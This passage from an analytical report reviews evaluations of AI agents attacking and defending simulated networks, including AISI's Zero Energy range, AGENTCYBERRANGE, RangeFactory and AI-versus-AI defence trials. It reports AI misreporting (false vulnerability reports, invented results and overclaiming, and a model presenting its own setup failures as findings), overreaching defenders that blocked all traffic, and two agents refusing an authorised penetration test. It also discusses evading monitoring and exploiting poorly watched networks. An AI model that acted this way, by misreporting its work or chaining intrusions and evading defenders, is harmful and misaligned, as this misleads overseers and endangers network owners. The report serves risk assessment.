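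Completing "The Last Ones" 30% of the time corresponds, by the arithmetic above, to a success rate of about 96% per step, and completing it 60% of the time to about 98%. An evaluator who tested the steps separately could easily miss a change that small. The same calculation for "Cooling Tower" gives only 84% per step, even though that range has less than a quarter as many steps. The number of steps depends on how AISI chose to divide the work, so it is a poor measure of how hard an attack is.

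Later models have done better. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI results from August 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32-step simulation. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which put open models roughly seven months behind. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

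At these prices, an attacker could afford to retry the whole attack. An agent that completes 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. But AISI's agents get a fresh copy of the network each time, while a real network would keep traces of earlier failures.

### Where chains of steps break

Completion rates don't explain why an agent failed. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, using a set of ranges that other researchers can download and run. They built eight company-like networks containing 156 machines, of which only 43 are part of an attack route. They included the rest because most machines in a real network are of no use to an intruder. In the hardest setting, the agent receives only the address of its entry point and has to take over as much of the network as it can.

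GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks on average. The other five systems completed between 5.7% and 15.0%. The benchmark counts progress machine by machine, so 31.7% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 completed almost a third of the networks. The best agents took over nearly everything in some networks but never got beyond the entry point in others.

When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more concrete hints, its success rate rose to 46.3%. At the most generous level, the hints included the network's layout and specific weaknesses in its machines. GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the tasks with this help, so not knowing where the weaknesses were can't have been its main obstacle.

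Liu and colleagues found two common problems in the failed runs. Agents spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have judged which ones were worth the effort. Agents were also bad at using what they had gained. In one typical failure, an agent took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the login details and background knowledge that would have led to the next systems. The agent would have got full marks on a test of the break-in alone.

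The agents also behaved inconsistently. GPT-5.5 failed to break into one machine using a ready-made tool, but in another attempt it wrote its own code and got in. Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded raised its score from 31.7% to 43.9%. GPT-5.5 could evidently do more than it did in a typical run, but it didn't reliably try the right alternative when its first approach failed.

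These agents had two hours and 500 steps for each network. Two of the weaker systems ran for more than 100 minutes on average, so the time limit probably cut off many of their attempts. GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes, so the limit probably cut off fewer of its attempts, but even a two-hour attempt is short compared with AISI's runs.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured chaining more directly. The researchers took 239 vulnerable systems that an AI agent had already broken into one at a time, and wrote software that combines them into three-layer networks. The attacker must break into one machine in each layer, using the access gained there to reach the next. Because the individual systems stay the same, the researchers could compare success at the entry point with success over two or three machines in the same network.

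Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got past the entry point failed to complete the path. If the two remaining machines were equally hard, an agent would have succeeded at each between 73% and 87% of the time. That is far below the success rate a 32-step attack would require at each step, although taking over a whole machine takes much more work than one of AISI's steps.

While building the networks, Jiang and colleagues first discarded combinations that clearly couldn't work, such as those where one break-in only let the attacker read files but the next required running commands. They then had an agent attack the remaining 1,840 networks, after giving it a working method for every machine. It completed 1,148 of them, or 62.4%. Methods that worked separately often failed in sequence, sometimes because the machine the agent now had to work from lacked a tool, or because the network blocked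 a connection the method relied on.

The final benchmark includes only those 1,148 networks, so every one has a route that an agent has already completed. A real network may not have a route that an agent can complete. The benchmark may therefore overstate agents' ability, and the failures it records are stronger evidence of their limits because they had an easier problem than a real intruder would.

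### GPT-6 Astra on separate tasks and on scenarios

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the same two models on separate tasks and on longer attacks. Irregular ran three sets of tests in collaboration with OpenAI. The Atomic Challenges are separate tasks in three areas. CyScenarioBench has multi-stage attacks in which an agent must plan, adapt and recover from failures. FrontierCyber sets goals on real, current software and devices with no planted weaknesses.

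| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results look much like small errors compounding over many steps. Twelve steps at 90% each would succeed 28% of the time, close to its 27% on the scenarios. But small errors on tasks like these can't explain the results of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% in two of the three areas and still failed about four in ten scenario attempts. The scenarios must require something that the easier separate tasks don't measure. Planning and recovery are obvious candidates. Evasion is another, because both models succeeded at only about half of the evasion tasks, though Irregular doesn't describe how much evasion the scenarios require.

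GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so it had the skills to complete nearly all of them. Its average was 59% mostly because it did not succeed reliably. An attacker who could start again would do considerably better than that average.

On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on challenges that Irregular had rated easy, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had done slightly better on hard challenges (17%) than on easy ones (14%), so Irregular's ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for models. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite.

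GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws along the way, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own code on the server. It also found a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the protective layer that confines code from a website. An attacker targeting an ordinary user's computer would need a second flaw to get through the sandbox, so the browser result is an impressive step but only part of such an attack.

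Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not capable of "successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### Zero Energy

AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. The builders followed many of the practices defenders recommend and did not plant a route for the agent to find.

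The network described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have a separate directory of accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

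The agent started on its own computer, connected to the network but without an account on it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, which it proved by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
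| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

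GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would do the same about 7% of the time. Its success rate on this network is still very probably much higher than the 60% the best model managed on "The Last Ones" earlier in the year, even though the new network was better protected.

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed completely in Zero Energy, although it had nearly completed "The Last Ones" and so could already carry out a long attack. Its failure suggests that the network required something it couldn't do at all. If the main obstacle had been small, random errors that add up, a model that capable might have got through occasionally.

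AISI's description of the successful runs offers a possible answer. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Those ranges had a prepared route, so an agent could succeed by recognising familiar weaknesses in the right order. In Zero Energy, the agent had to work out what the steps were.

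### The limits of the Zero Energy result

The most important limit is that the agents had an easier start than AISI intended. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz, a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. They could therefore skip part of the planned attack, so the result is weak evidence about how they would have dealt with the outer defences.

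Real networks have misconfigurations too, and AISI had built the range to see whether a model could find weaknesses that nobody had planted, so using this one was a success. But a test of chaining also needs to account for how much the misconfiguration shortened the attack. The simplest way to find out would be a run on a corrected network.

The agents' goal was also narrow. Administrative control is a major step in many attacks because it gives an intruder access to almost everything in that part of the network. But an espionage group would then have to find documents, recognise which ones mattered and get them out. The agents didn't have to do any of this, and they had no reason to keep their access after recovering the password.

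The simulated company was small and kept all its systems on its own premises. AISI notes that this is unusual, because most organisations now rely on cloud services for identity checks, administration and security. The network also had no real users and none of the neglected old equipment that builds up in a real company. A larger network would take longer to explore, but neglected equipment and careless users might give an intruder more ways in, so it isn't clear whether a typical company would be harder or easier for these models to attack.

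AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including a feature that guards login credentials, because they worked badly inside a simulation. This may have made it easier for the agents to obtain the credential they were after. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13. Many real organisations are at least that slow to update, but the models weren't tested against a fully updated network.

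Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system was there to investigate an alarm and respond.

AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to make them refuse or block requests to attack systems. That was a reasonable way to measure skill, since refusals would have hidden it. But as AISI points out, the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

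Some of the test's limits may have led it to understate what the models can do. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or guidance from a person could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be more relevant for a state agency that already has skilled operators.

### How the NCSC and OpenAI read the result

The NCSC responded on December 1, the day AISI published. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, argues that the progress of leading models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC describing the result as "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC advises IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

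The argument for applying the result to "all organisations" is that many companies are less well protected than Zero Energy. If a model can defeat separate account systems, encrypted traffic and a dedicated administrators' workstation, a company without them has little reason to feel safe. The main weakness of this argument is that some companies with worse technical protection have staff who respond to alarms, and Zero Energy had no such staff.

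The advice to expose fewer systems concerns how an intruder first gets in, where the Zero Energy result is least informative. The advice is still sensible, but real attacks support it better. For example, the automated system that Google reported in November 2026 relied on flaws that already had fixes. The NCSC helped review the range, so it knew the test well, but its statement isn't an independent check of AISI's findings.

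On OpenAI's risk scale, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber security if it has either of two abilities, which OpenAI describes in a statement on its next models. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

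According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. Zero Energy is close to the second condition, because the agents received an objective and had to devise the attack themselves. The unintended access makes the "start to finish" part less certain.

Irregular's conclusion about "fully hardened targets" seems to conflict with this, even though AISI and Irregular both tested GPT-6 Astra. They probably mean different things by "hardened". Many of Irregular's challenges involve a single product, where the attacker may have to find a flaw that the maker missed. A network offers more opportunities because it contains many products and depends on how people have connected them. Zero Energy was well protected by the standards of company networks, but the agents still got in through its router.

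### From hours to months

Zero Energy rules out the strongest version of the sceptical argument, that agents can do separate tasks but lose track of their goal in a long attack. Two models completed 23 runs without a failure, and half of GPT-6 Astra's runs took at least 42.6 hours. The models can't have followed a published solution, because AISI had just built the network. The best models can now pursue one goal for more than 40 hours, at least in a network that doesn't change and has no active defence.

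All 23 runs took place in the same network, so they are much better evidence of how reliably the models can carry out whole attacks there than of how they would do elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly reliable in that network but failed often on CyScenarioBench, where it scored 59%. AISI or Irregular would need to run these models on many different well-protected networks to learn which result is more typical.

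None of these tests required an agent to keep building on findings that were going out of date. In a range, a password found in the first hour will normally still work in the last, and a map of the network stays accurate. Volt Typhoon's operators had to renew their stolen credentials over several years. An agent in that position would have to notice which of its old findings were no longer true, and repair earlier steps of the attack while adding new ones.

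State campaigns such as SolarWinds and the attack on Ukraine's power grid also spanned several organisations. Each range described here covers only one, so an agent can complete them all without planning an attack across several organisations.

The length of an attack also matters. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps but can't recover from failures would complete 72% of 32-step attacks and only 4% of 320-step attacks. The Astra models must have recovered from many failed experiments during their hours in Zero Energy, where a failed experiment used up only time and tokens. A campaign of several months would give an agent many more chances both to recover and to make a mistake it couldn't undo.

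## What changes when someone is defending the network

Getting noticed is often the mistake that an intruder can't undo. Most published tests of AI have little in them that could notice an agent, and even less that could act against it. Researchers who describe a test network as "defended" may mean any of four things:

- hardened systems, where the owner closed known weaknesses and limited each account's powers before the attack began;
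- automated protection, meaning software that blocks or reports suspicious activity by itself;
- a cost for alerts, so that setting off an alarm lowers the agent's score or ends its attempt;
- responders, who are people or AI systems that investigate alarms and act against the intruder during the attack.

Hardening and automated protection make the agent's task more difficult, but the network stays much the same while the agent works. Responders change the network in reaction to what the agent has done.

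Two papers add defences to tests of AI. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) places some of its targets behind firewalls. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) puts AI defenders into simulated networks.

| Test | Hardened systems | Automated protection | Cost for alerts | Responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical CTF challenge | No | Rarely | No | No |
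| "The Last Ones" | No | No | No | No |
| PACEbench, defended scenarios | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zero Energy | Yes | Yes | None reported | No |
| Attack-defence contest in *Cybersecurity AI* | No | None reported | Only if the rival team reacts | AI |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Some networks | Some networks | Only if the defender reacts | AI |

Penalizing agents for triggering alerts could change their scores a great deal. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 100 failed attempts on the way to its goal, and each has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the intrusion. The agent would succeed 37% of the time. If the chance were 3%, it would succeed about 5% of the time. In a range with no penalty for alerts, it would succeed in every run. The example assumes that someone acts on every alarm, which is optimistic, as the US Justice Department's early encounter with the SolarWinds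 intrusion shows.

### Attack-and-defence contests

The 2025 trial in *Cybersecurity AI* set two teams of AI agents against each other in 23 matches of 15 minutes each. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, and the teams had identical vulnerable machines. The defender could log in to its own team's machine with full control, while the attacker knew only the address of the other team's machine.

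| What counted as success | Share of the 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the rival's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: fixing at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: fixing a flaw and keeping all services running | 23.9% |
| Defence: both of these, with no intrusion at any point | 15.2% |

Under the loosest definition of success, the defenders succeeded almost twice as often as the attackers. That difference was statistically significant, but it was not under the two stricter definitions. More than half of the defenders that fixed a flaw also had a service go down at some point, which a company would not consider a successful defence.

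With only 46 entries, the test could have missed a fairly large gap between attack and defence, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they were equally hard. The attackers were also weak. They failed to get in 72% of the time, even though only 15% of defenders met the strictest standard, so most failed attacks didn't face a complete defence. The most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything and all services stayed up. The balance could easily have been different with better attackers or longer matches.

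### Firewalls

The defended scenarios in PACEbench test automated protection without any responders. Liu, Huang and colleagues put web applications with known flaws behind three widely used web application firewalls, which filter suspicious requests to a website. The firewalls were up to date and had no publicly known weaknesses. Seven models had up to five attempts at each of the three scenarios, and none succeeded. Liu, Huang and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not yet pose a general threat.

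That conclusion is now out of date. The best of the seven models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By late 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy in every completed run while automatic security software was running. This shows that automated protection no longer reliably stops the best models, but not that newer models would get past PACEbench's firewalls, because the two tests used different kinds of protection.

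### AI defenders inside a simulated network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same networks with and without an AI defender. In these comparisons, the attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which benefits if AI defenders look effective because it supplies alias2-mini to organisations that want to run security AI on their own machines.

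On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to capture as many flags as it could.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| A defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

One defender in control of every machine stopped the attacker completely and cost less than $7 per session. In the larger network, however, the defenders did this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which the stricter scoring in *Cybersecurity AI* would have counted as a failure. These results therefore show that an AI can shut a network down faster than another AI can break into it, which is a much smaller achievement than defending a network people are using.

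Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two networks from a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. The first imitates a technology firm. With no defender, the attacker took over 11 machines in 4 hours and 11 minutes. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker took over only 6 machines in 12 hours and 9 minutes, but it still gained control of the firm's central account system. Opus 4.6 had changed the passwords and blocked the attacker's address, but had overlooked a weakness in its own monitoring system. When alias2-mini defended the network, the attacker did about as well as it had with no defender, and alias2-mini accidentally locked itself out in the fourth hour.

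The second network imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker eventually took over 16 machines when the network was undefended, and none against either defender. This comparison exaggerates the defenders' effect, because the attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions on the undefended network, while the defended runs lasted 6 hours and 53 minutes and 4 hours and 39 minutes. In its first undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, the attacker took over only three machines.

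Hardening also explains some of the defenders' success in the second network. The smaller defender put many of its measures in the wrong places, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its success mainly to existing protections, such as strong passwords. Opus 4.6 contributed more actively, detecting the attacker after 32 minutes and shutting it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried to get back in for the next six hours but failed.

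These runs come closest here to testing adaptation, and the attacker's attempts to adapt succeeded in one network and failed in the other. Each combination of network and defender had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences in time.

### Twenty more runs

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 further runs on the same two commercial networks. The attacker, again Opus 4.6, had instructions to imitate one of five state hacking groups. It broke into the technology firm's network in all ten runs there. The ten runs on the healthcare and government network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

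The defender affected how many machines the attacker took over, although Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network alone decided who won. At the technology firm, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. A company that loses five machines is probably much better off than one that loses ten, even if both count as compromised.

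One of the nine runs that the researchers counted as defended was marginal, because the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. A company can't stop defending its network after six hours, but it may have fewer people watching at night or during holidays, and an intruder can wait for those times to act.

The defenders took from eight minutes to more than two hours to first detect the attackers, and in three runs they never did. When they succeeded, they were much faster than the median of 14 days in real companies. But they had several advantages that security staff usually lack. They knew an attack was coming and began work half an hour before it. Real security staff may watch for months without seeing a serious intrusion, and most of the alarms they investigate are false.

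### When the defence does damage

An automated defender must decide how sure to be before it acts. *OpenSec* (2026) tests this by putting models in the role of responder and including misleading evidence. GPT-5.2 began cutting off systems at the fourth step, before the attacker had begun moving between machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before doing so. Acting early limits the damage from a real intrusion but disrupts the business when the alarm is false. *OpenSec* notes that a model can classify most alerts correctly and still act on nearly all of them.

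People may still be better at this restraint. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with human operators over 134 episodes, some of which included simulated staff doing ordinary work. The human operators were best at avoiding false alerts. One automated defender kept the damage from attacks lowest, but its own defensive measures had the highest costs. Another had the best overall score, largely because its measures cost less. These results show why a company might hesitate to let software disconnect its servers.

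The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, makes a broader version of this argument. Its author, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, opens by quoting the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker mostly faces problems that an AI agent can work on directly, such as whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. A defender usually needs other people to agree before changing a system they depend on, and a more capable agent doesn't remove that need.

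Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. But Chismon also thinks defenders can do a lot to make better use of AI agents.

The AI defenders in the ranges fit his argument well. They had administrative passwords for every machine and nobody to object when they blocked all traffic, so the tests removed the political part of the problem. The same defenders could probably do less in a real company. The maxim is less accurate about attackers who work for states. An intelligence service has its own politics, as Smeets's account of cyber forces suggests, and its operators may also have to wait for approval.

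### Whether stealth is a separate skill

Some researchers doubt that undefended tests can show much about stealth, because an agent gains nothing by being quiet in them. The best evidence that stealth is a separate skill is that GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the multi-stage scenarios but scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, only one point higher than Sol. If better planning automatically improved evasion, the evasion score should have risen more.

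Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of its 22 tasks at least once. Because the model succeeded every time in the other two areas, both of the tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. Since the 22 tasks cover three areas, the evasion score is probably based on far fewer than 22. A score based on so few tasks can stay flat while one or two are just out of reach, then jump when the next model solves them. The comparison also involves only two models, both from OpenAI.

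The 20 runs by Balassone and colleagues give some support to the same view. None of the attackers used established methods of hiding their activity, even when imitating APT29, the Russian intelligence group that the US government blames for the SolarWinds hack. In eight of the runs at the technology firm, though, the attackers showed what the researchers regard as an emergent form of stealth. Real AI-run intrusions have often left noisy traces too. But noise is only weak evidence that an agent can't be quiet. The researchers judged success by the number of machines the attacker took over, and an agent with that goal may have had little reason to slow down.

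The opposing view is that an agent able to plan, experiment and recover from failure will also learn to avoid defenders. The Astra models' behaviour in Zero Energy supports this view, since they formed and tested hypotheses about protected systems. So does the run in which Opus 4.6 regained access to the technology firm's network after the defender changed the passwords.

In both cases, though, the agents could see that something had failed. An intruder whose password is rejected knows to try something else, but can't see an alarm on the security team's screen, and the team may watch for a while before it acts. An agent that recovers well from being blocked might therefore still be bad at noticing that someone is watching it. None of these tests measured this directly.

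### How closely networks are watched

Stealth also matters less if few people are looking. AISI tested its own defences by letting several models probe a staging version of its research platform, a separate copy used for trials. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

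The staging platform had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced system correctly identified some of its aggressive behaviour as unusual. AISI doesn't describe anyone responding to these warnings, so the exercise shows only that a defender with the more advanced system would have had a chance to act.

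Recent attacks also suggest that many networks are easy targets. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means. In November the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Because these attacks were discovered, they are better evidence of weak protection than of weak monitoring.

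State campaigns are different partly because their targets include ministries and large companies with good security teams. But even these organisations have poorly monitored places like those the BRICKSTORM intruders chose. An agent would need to recognise these places, which may take less skill than hiding from a team that is watching closely. It would also need to stay in them, and a single careless attempt to move elsewhere could undo months of work.

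### Results that would move each side

In April 2026, AISI wrote that it couldn't say for sure whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It planned to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (security software on individual machines) and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added hardening and automated protection, but no security team.

If a model does about as well against capable responders as it does in the same network without them, people who regard stealth as a separate skill should change their minds. The responders would have to keep the company's services running. They would also have to be skilled, since alias2-mini's defence of the technology firm made almost no difference. A sharp rise in evasion scores would be weaker evidence, because a short evasion task may not involve anyone who reacts.

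The opposing view would be much less plausible if evasion scores stayed near 50% through several more generations of models while other scores kept rising. It would also be less plausible if a model that succeeded in every undefended run failed in most runs with responders. That result wouldn't weaken the argument about poorly watched networks, because a model that can't get past a good security team may still do very well against an organisation without one.

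## Patience and judgement when there is no flag to find

Even in a network that nobody is watching, an intruder has to decide what is worth doing next. People who build capture-the-flag tests make many of those decisions in advance, so the player knows that a solution exists, what counts as success and when to stop. An intruder in a real network may be looking for something that isn't there, may not know whether a stolen file matters, and has no clear point at which to stop.

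Some newer tests give less of this help. Zero Energy had no planted route, and FrontierCyber has no planted weaknesses. But the agents in both tests still had a stated goal, and in Zero Energy they could recognise the password they needed when they found it.

In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents without such a "win condition" tended to report flaws that didn't exist, exaggerate minor ones and confuse useful access with noise. A flag also kept them working after partial progress, when they might otherwise have stopped. Wiz Research and Irregular don't say how often agents did these things, and their figures come from runs that had flags.

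### What patience and judgement consist of

Each word covers several skills, which the documented campaigns required to different degrees.

| | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Keeping a goal and a record over long periods | Volt Typhoon's operators returned to the same victims for years and renewed old credentials |
| Patience | Waiting without acting | They did very little with access that worked |
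| Patience | Holding back an action that would risk the access | They may have avoided using stolen accounts outside the victim's working hours |
| Judgement | Choosing targets | The SolarWinds intruders hacked fewer than 100 of nearly 18,000 possible customers |
| Judgement | Telling real findings from false ones | The people behind GTG-1002 had to check claims that Claude had made up |
| Judgement | Deciding when to stop | The SolarWinds intruders removed their code in June 2020, probably because they had enough victims |

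An agent could be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might keep accurate notes on a network for a year but still risk detection by logging in with a stolen password at three in the morning.

### Choosing where to look

Wiz Research and Irregular built ten web challenges based on real security failures, including ones at an airline and a bank. An experienced tester solved all ten first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine, for less than $10 per success. They succeeded in only 30 to 60% of runs on three of the nine, but a run cost about $2, so an attacker could afford to try again.

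The researchers then pointed the agents at the web domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find weaknesses anywhere on it. The flags were still there, but the agents now had to choose where to concentrate. They often found several flags in a run but never all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as before. The agents jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, whereas the human tester narrowed the search when something looked promising.

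The penalty cost so little money that a criminal would hardly notice it. But the test was also much easier than choosing victims for an espionage campaign, because every flag was worth the same. The agents only had to find the weak sites, not work out which organisation held anything valuable.

An agent showed a related weakness in a real incident, when Wiz, a cloud security company, was investigating how someone had got into a customer's system. Investigators gave the agent three locations from an earlier search, and it spent an hour and about 500 actions on them without success. A human investigator widened the search and found an exposed management page in about five minutes.

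The comparison favours the human, who had already watched the agent fail and used a search list almost six times as long as the list that the agent's starting points came from. It is also a single case with a model from 2025. However, GPT-5.5 had a similar problem in the 2026 ranges that Liu, Dai and colleagues built, where it spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

### Real findings and false ones

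In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used no flags. Ten professionals looked for flaws in a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and real users. Each was paid $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. AI agents attempted the same job from the same kind of computer.

Lin and colleagues also built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to several sub-agents at once and a separate step checks their reports. They ran two versions for 16 hours each, one using only GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models, but counted only the first ten hours. Entrants scored points for how technically difficult their findings were and how serious the flaws were.

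| Entrant | Place out of 15 | Score | Flaws reported | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

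Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third stalled during its early exploration of the network.

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, which is impressive for late 2025, but ARTEMIS's reports were less reliable than theirs. Only two of the professionals' 71 reports were false (3%), compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS (32%). The scoring formula doesn't deduct points for false reports, so ARTEMIS's second place doesn't reflect this weakness.

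A company loses some time checking a false report, but an intruder who believes one could waste days or make a failed login attempt that someone notices. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only redirected it to the login page. Lin and colleagues note that a person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately, and they expect agents that can use graphical software to avoid many such mistakes.

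The university network was more realistic than a cyber range, but the test still left out much of what makes a campaign difficult. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Professional tests of this kind usually take one or two weeks. The sample was too small to compare individual entrants reliably, and newer models may make fewer false reports.

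### Picking out what matters

More recent evidence on judgement comes mostly from outside hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored each model on the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee that the model's work met.

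*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating such small token budgets that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An intruder who made the same kind of mistake might conclude that a server was well protected when the intruder's own tool was at fault.

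In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

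These weaknesses don't prevent successful attacks, because GPT-6.2 Astra also completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Breaking into a network gives an agent frequent feedback, since a password either works or doesn't. A researcher who has chosen the wrong finding may get no sign of the mistake. Epoch's results therefore bear more on the part of espionage that follows a break-in, when someone has to read stolen documents and decide which ones matter. Even there, some of Epoch's requirements are matters of house style, which an intelligence service wouldn't care about.

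Another test of research work suggests that agents overstate their results far more often than they drift from the goal. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports 625 cases of overclaiming, 125 of invented results and 62 of goal drift across eight models and 100 research tasks. If each model attempted each task once, that is overclaiming in 78% of runs and goal drift in 8%. The models differed widely, with between 3 and 36 cases of invented results each, so a state agency would have good reason to care which model it used.

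### Deciding when to stop

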